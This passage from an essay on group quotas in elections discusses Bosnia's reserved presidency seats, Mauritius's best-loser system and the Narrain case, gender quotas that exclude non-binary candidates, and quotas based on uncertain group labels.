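The court ruled for the two men by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and by 16 to 1 on the presidency. Judge Mijović, who dissented on the House of Peoples, objected that the majority had not properly examined the circumstances in which the constitution came about.

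The judgment doesn't forbid ethnic quotas. The court said Bosnia need not abandon power-sharing completely, and that states may treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities" between them. It objected to a system that shut some citizens out altogether.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had proposed replacing the reserved seats with a maximum of one presidency member from each people and one from the Others. This would admit Others but no longer guarantee each people a seat. Suppose the Federation elects two members, and the leading candidates are two Bosniaks with 300,000 and 250,000 votes, an Other with 200,000 and a Croat with 150,000. Under the present rules, the first Bosniak and the Croat win. Under the proposal, the first Bosniak and the Other win, and the presidency has no Croat. The second Bosniak loses both times despite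 having more votes than one of the winners, a drawback the Commission acknowledged.

Bosnia has still not passed the constitutional amendment needed to change the rule. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported in July that Others remained ineligible for the presidency in the election due that October. In 2022, the international official who oversees the peace agreement enlarged the Federation's upper house, raising the seats for Others from 7 of 58 to 11 of 80. But Others still can't become president or vice-president of the Federation. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the "Others" in Bosnia and Herzegovina* adds that in practice they can't choose who holds the seats set aside for them.

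Lana Velic, a Sarajevo city councillor who doesn't say which group her parents come from, describes the result in Qantara's *In ethnically split Bosnia, 'others' are on the outside*: "We are like ghosts in our country."

### Candidates who refused to name a community

In Mauritius, every candidate has to declare a community, and the dispute concerned candidates who refused. The constitution recognises Hindus, Muslims, Sino-Mauritians and a "General Population", which includes everyone whose "way of life" doesn't place them in one of the other three. Voters directly elect 62 members of parliament, and up to eight "best losers" then receive extra seats to improve the balance between these communities.

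The UN Human Rights Committee's *Devianand Narrain et al. v. Mauritius* (2013) concerns nine members of a small party, Rezistans ek Alternativ, who left this part of the form blank in 2005. They said they didn't know what "way of life" meant and couldn't place themselves in any of the four communities. A Mauritian court had already struggled with the phrase in 2000. It mentioned clothes, food, religion, music and films, and observed that to apply the test, a judge would have to watch citizens' private lives like Big Brother. A rich Hindu might live more like a rich Sino-Mauritian than like a poor Hindu.

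Officials rejected the nine candidates, but a court ordered their names back onto the list and they stood in the 2005 election. None won. Later that year, the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration was compulsory. In 2010, officials rejected 104 of the 545 candidacies because they lacked the declaration.

The nine argued that a candidate who declared no community should simply be unable to become a best loser. The government replied that officials need the labels of other candidates too, and the formula supports this. For each extra seat, officials calculate

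population of the community / (seats it already holds + 1).

The seat goes to the community with the highest result among those that have a suitable losing candidate. For the last four seats, party also matters. The following example uses two communities and invented numbers.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 240,000 | 140,000 |
| Seats if every winner declares | 19 | 11 |
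| Result of the formula | 12,000 | 11,667 |
| Seats if one winner from B doesn't declare | 19 | 10 |
| Result of the formula | 12,000 | 12,727 |

A gets the extra seat if everyone declares, but B gets it if one of B's winners leaves the form blank. So a voluntary declaration would let a community gain seats by having its most popular candidates not declare. Officials could prevent this by putting everyone who doesn't declare into the General Population, but that would assign a label to people who had refused one.

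The population figures matter just as much, and Mauritius was still using the 1972 census, the last to ask about community. If B had grown to 150,000 people since then, its result with 11 seats would be 12,500, and it should have received the extra seat even if everyone had declared.

The UN Human Rights Committee based its July 2012 decision on this point. It found that requiring candidates to declare a community was arbitrary without up-to-date population figures, and violated their right to stand for election. It told Mauritius to update the figures and to reconsider whether it still needed a community-based system. The committee expressed no view on the electoral system itself and didn't decide whether a compulsory declaration would be acceptable with a new census. *What was really decided?*, in the Mauritius Times, criticised the ruling for ignoring how the best-loser seats work and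 asked what would happen if Mauritians wanted to keep them.

According to LALIT, a Mauritian party that wants to abolish the best-loser system, the leaders of all the main parties favoured dropping the declaration after the ruling but disagreed about what to do with the extra seats. Parliament lifted the declaration requirement only for the 2014 election, and the requirement applied again in 2019. CCPR Centre's *Narrain et al. v. Mauritius* records that the UN committee graded the country's response B2, meaning partial progress, and continued its follow-up.

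### Non-binary candidates

A rule that requires equal numbers of women and men has the same flaw as the Bosnian presidency. If five of ten seats must go to women and five to men, a candidate who is neither can't win, however many votes they get, unless they stand as a woman or a man and accept a label they consider false.

Several other rules avoid this. Suppose six candidates stand for four seats: three men with 60, 50 and 40 points, two women with 45 and 30, and a non-binary candidate with 55.

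| Rule | Winners' points | Total | Non-binary candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women and two men | 60, 50, 45, 30 | 185 | No |
| At least two women | 60, 55, 45, 30 | 190 | Yes |
| At most two men | 60, 55, 50, 45 | 210 | Yes |
| Women and men differ by at most one | 60, 55, 50, 45 | 210 | Yes |

Requiring a minimum number of women protects women most directly. Non-binary candidates then compete with men and the remaining women for the other seats. Setting a maximum number of men, as the constitution of Israel's Democratit party does, treats women and non-binary people alike but guarantees neither group a seat, and in the example only one woman wins.

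The last rule leaves non-binary members out of the count, as Ianovski's constraints did with independents, and balances men and women among the rest. The Democratic Party in the United States uses this approach for its convention delegates. If the number of seats left for men and women is odd, one gender gets an extra member.

The choice depends on the purpose of the quota. If it is meant to make up for the exclusion of women, a minimum for women does so without closing the committee to anyone. A maximum for men is enough if the aim is to prevent men from dominating, but it gives men an incentive to register as non-binary, and officials have even fewer records for checking that claim than for checking a claim to be a woman.

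Any such rule can also force people to disclose something private. Organisers could keep the labels confidential, but then losing candidates couldn't check the count. At the least, organisers could tell candidates before nomination what will be published, and let them decline a label and compete only for seats that don't require one.

### When labels remain uncertain

Sometimes organisers can only estimate the probability that a candidate belongs to a group, for example when software infers gender from first names. Suppose a committee of ten needs at least four women, and the organisers choose six men and four people who each have an 80 percent chance of being a woman. If these probabilities are independent, the committee has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of meeting the requirement.

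One remedy is to add up the probabilities instead of counting labels. Five such people give an expected total of 5 × 0.8 = 4 women, which meets the quota on average. But the chance of at least four women is only 74 percent, and the organisers would have to choose six such people to raise it to 90 percent.

Mehrotra and Celis (2021) study this approach in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, with online recruitment and image search in mind. They find that enforcing a quota while ignoring errors in the labels can make the selection less fair than having no quota. Their method uses the probabilities of group membership and is very likely to come within a small proportion of the target. Using it in an election would mean giving someone a seat because of a guess about their gender, which the organisers could instead ask candidates to state.

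Election organisers can instead find out which labels affect the result by changing one candidate's label at a time, repeating the count and checking whether the winners change. In the example at the start of this section, the labels of a, b and c matter, but d's doesn't, because c wins the women's seat either way. With 100 candidates and a separable score, this takes 100 quick recounts, although it can miss cases where two errors matter only in combination. The organisers can then examine the decisive labels more closely. They should settle what counts as evidence before the vote, because after the count everyone will know whose seat depends on the decision.
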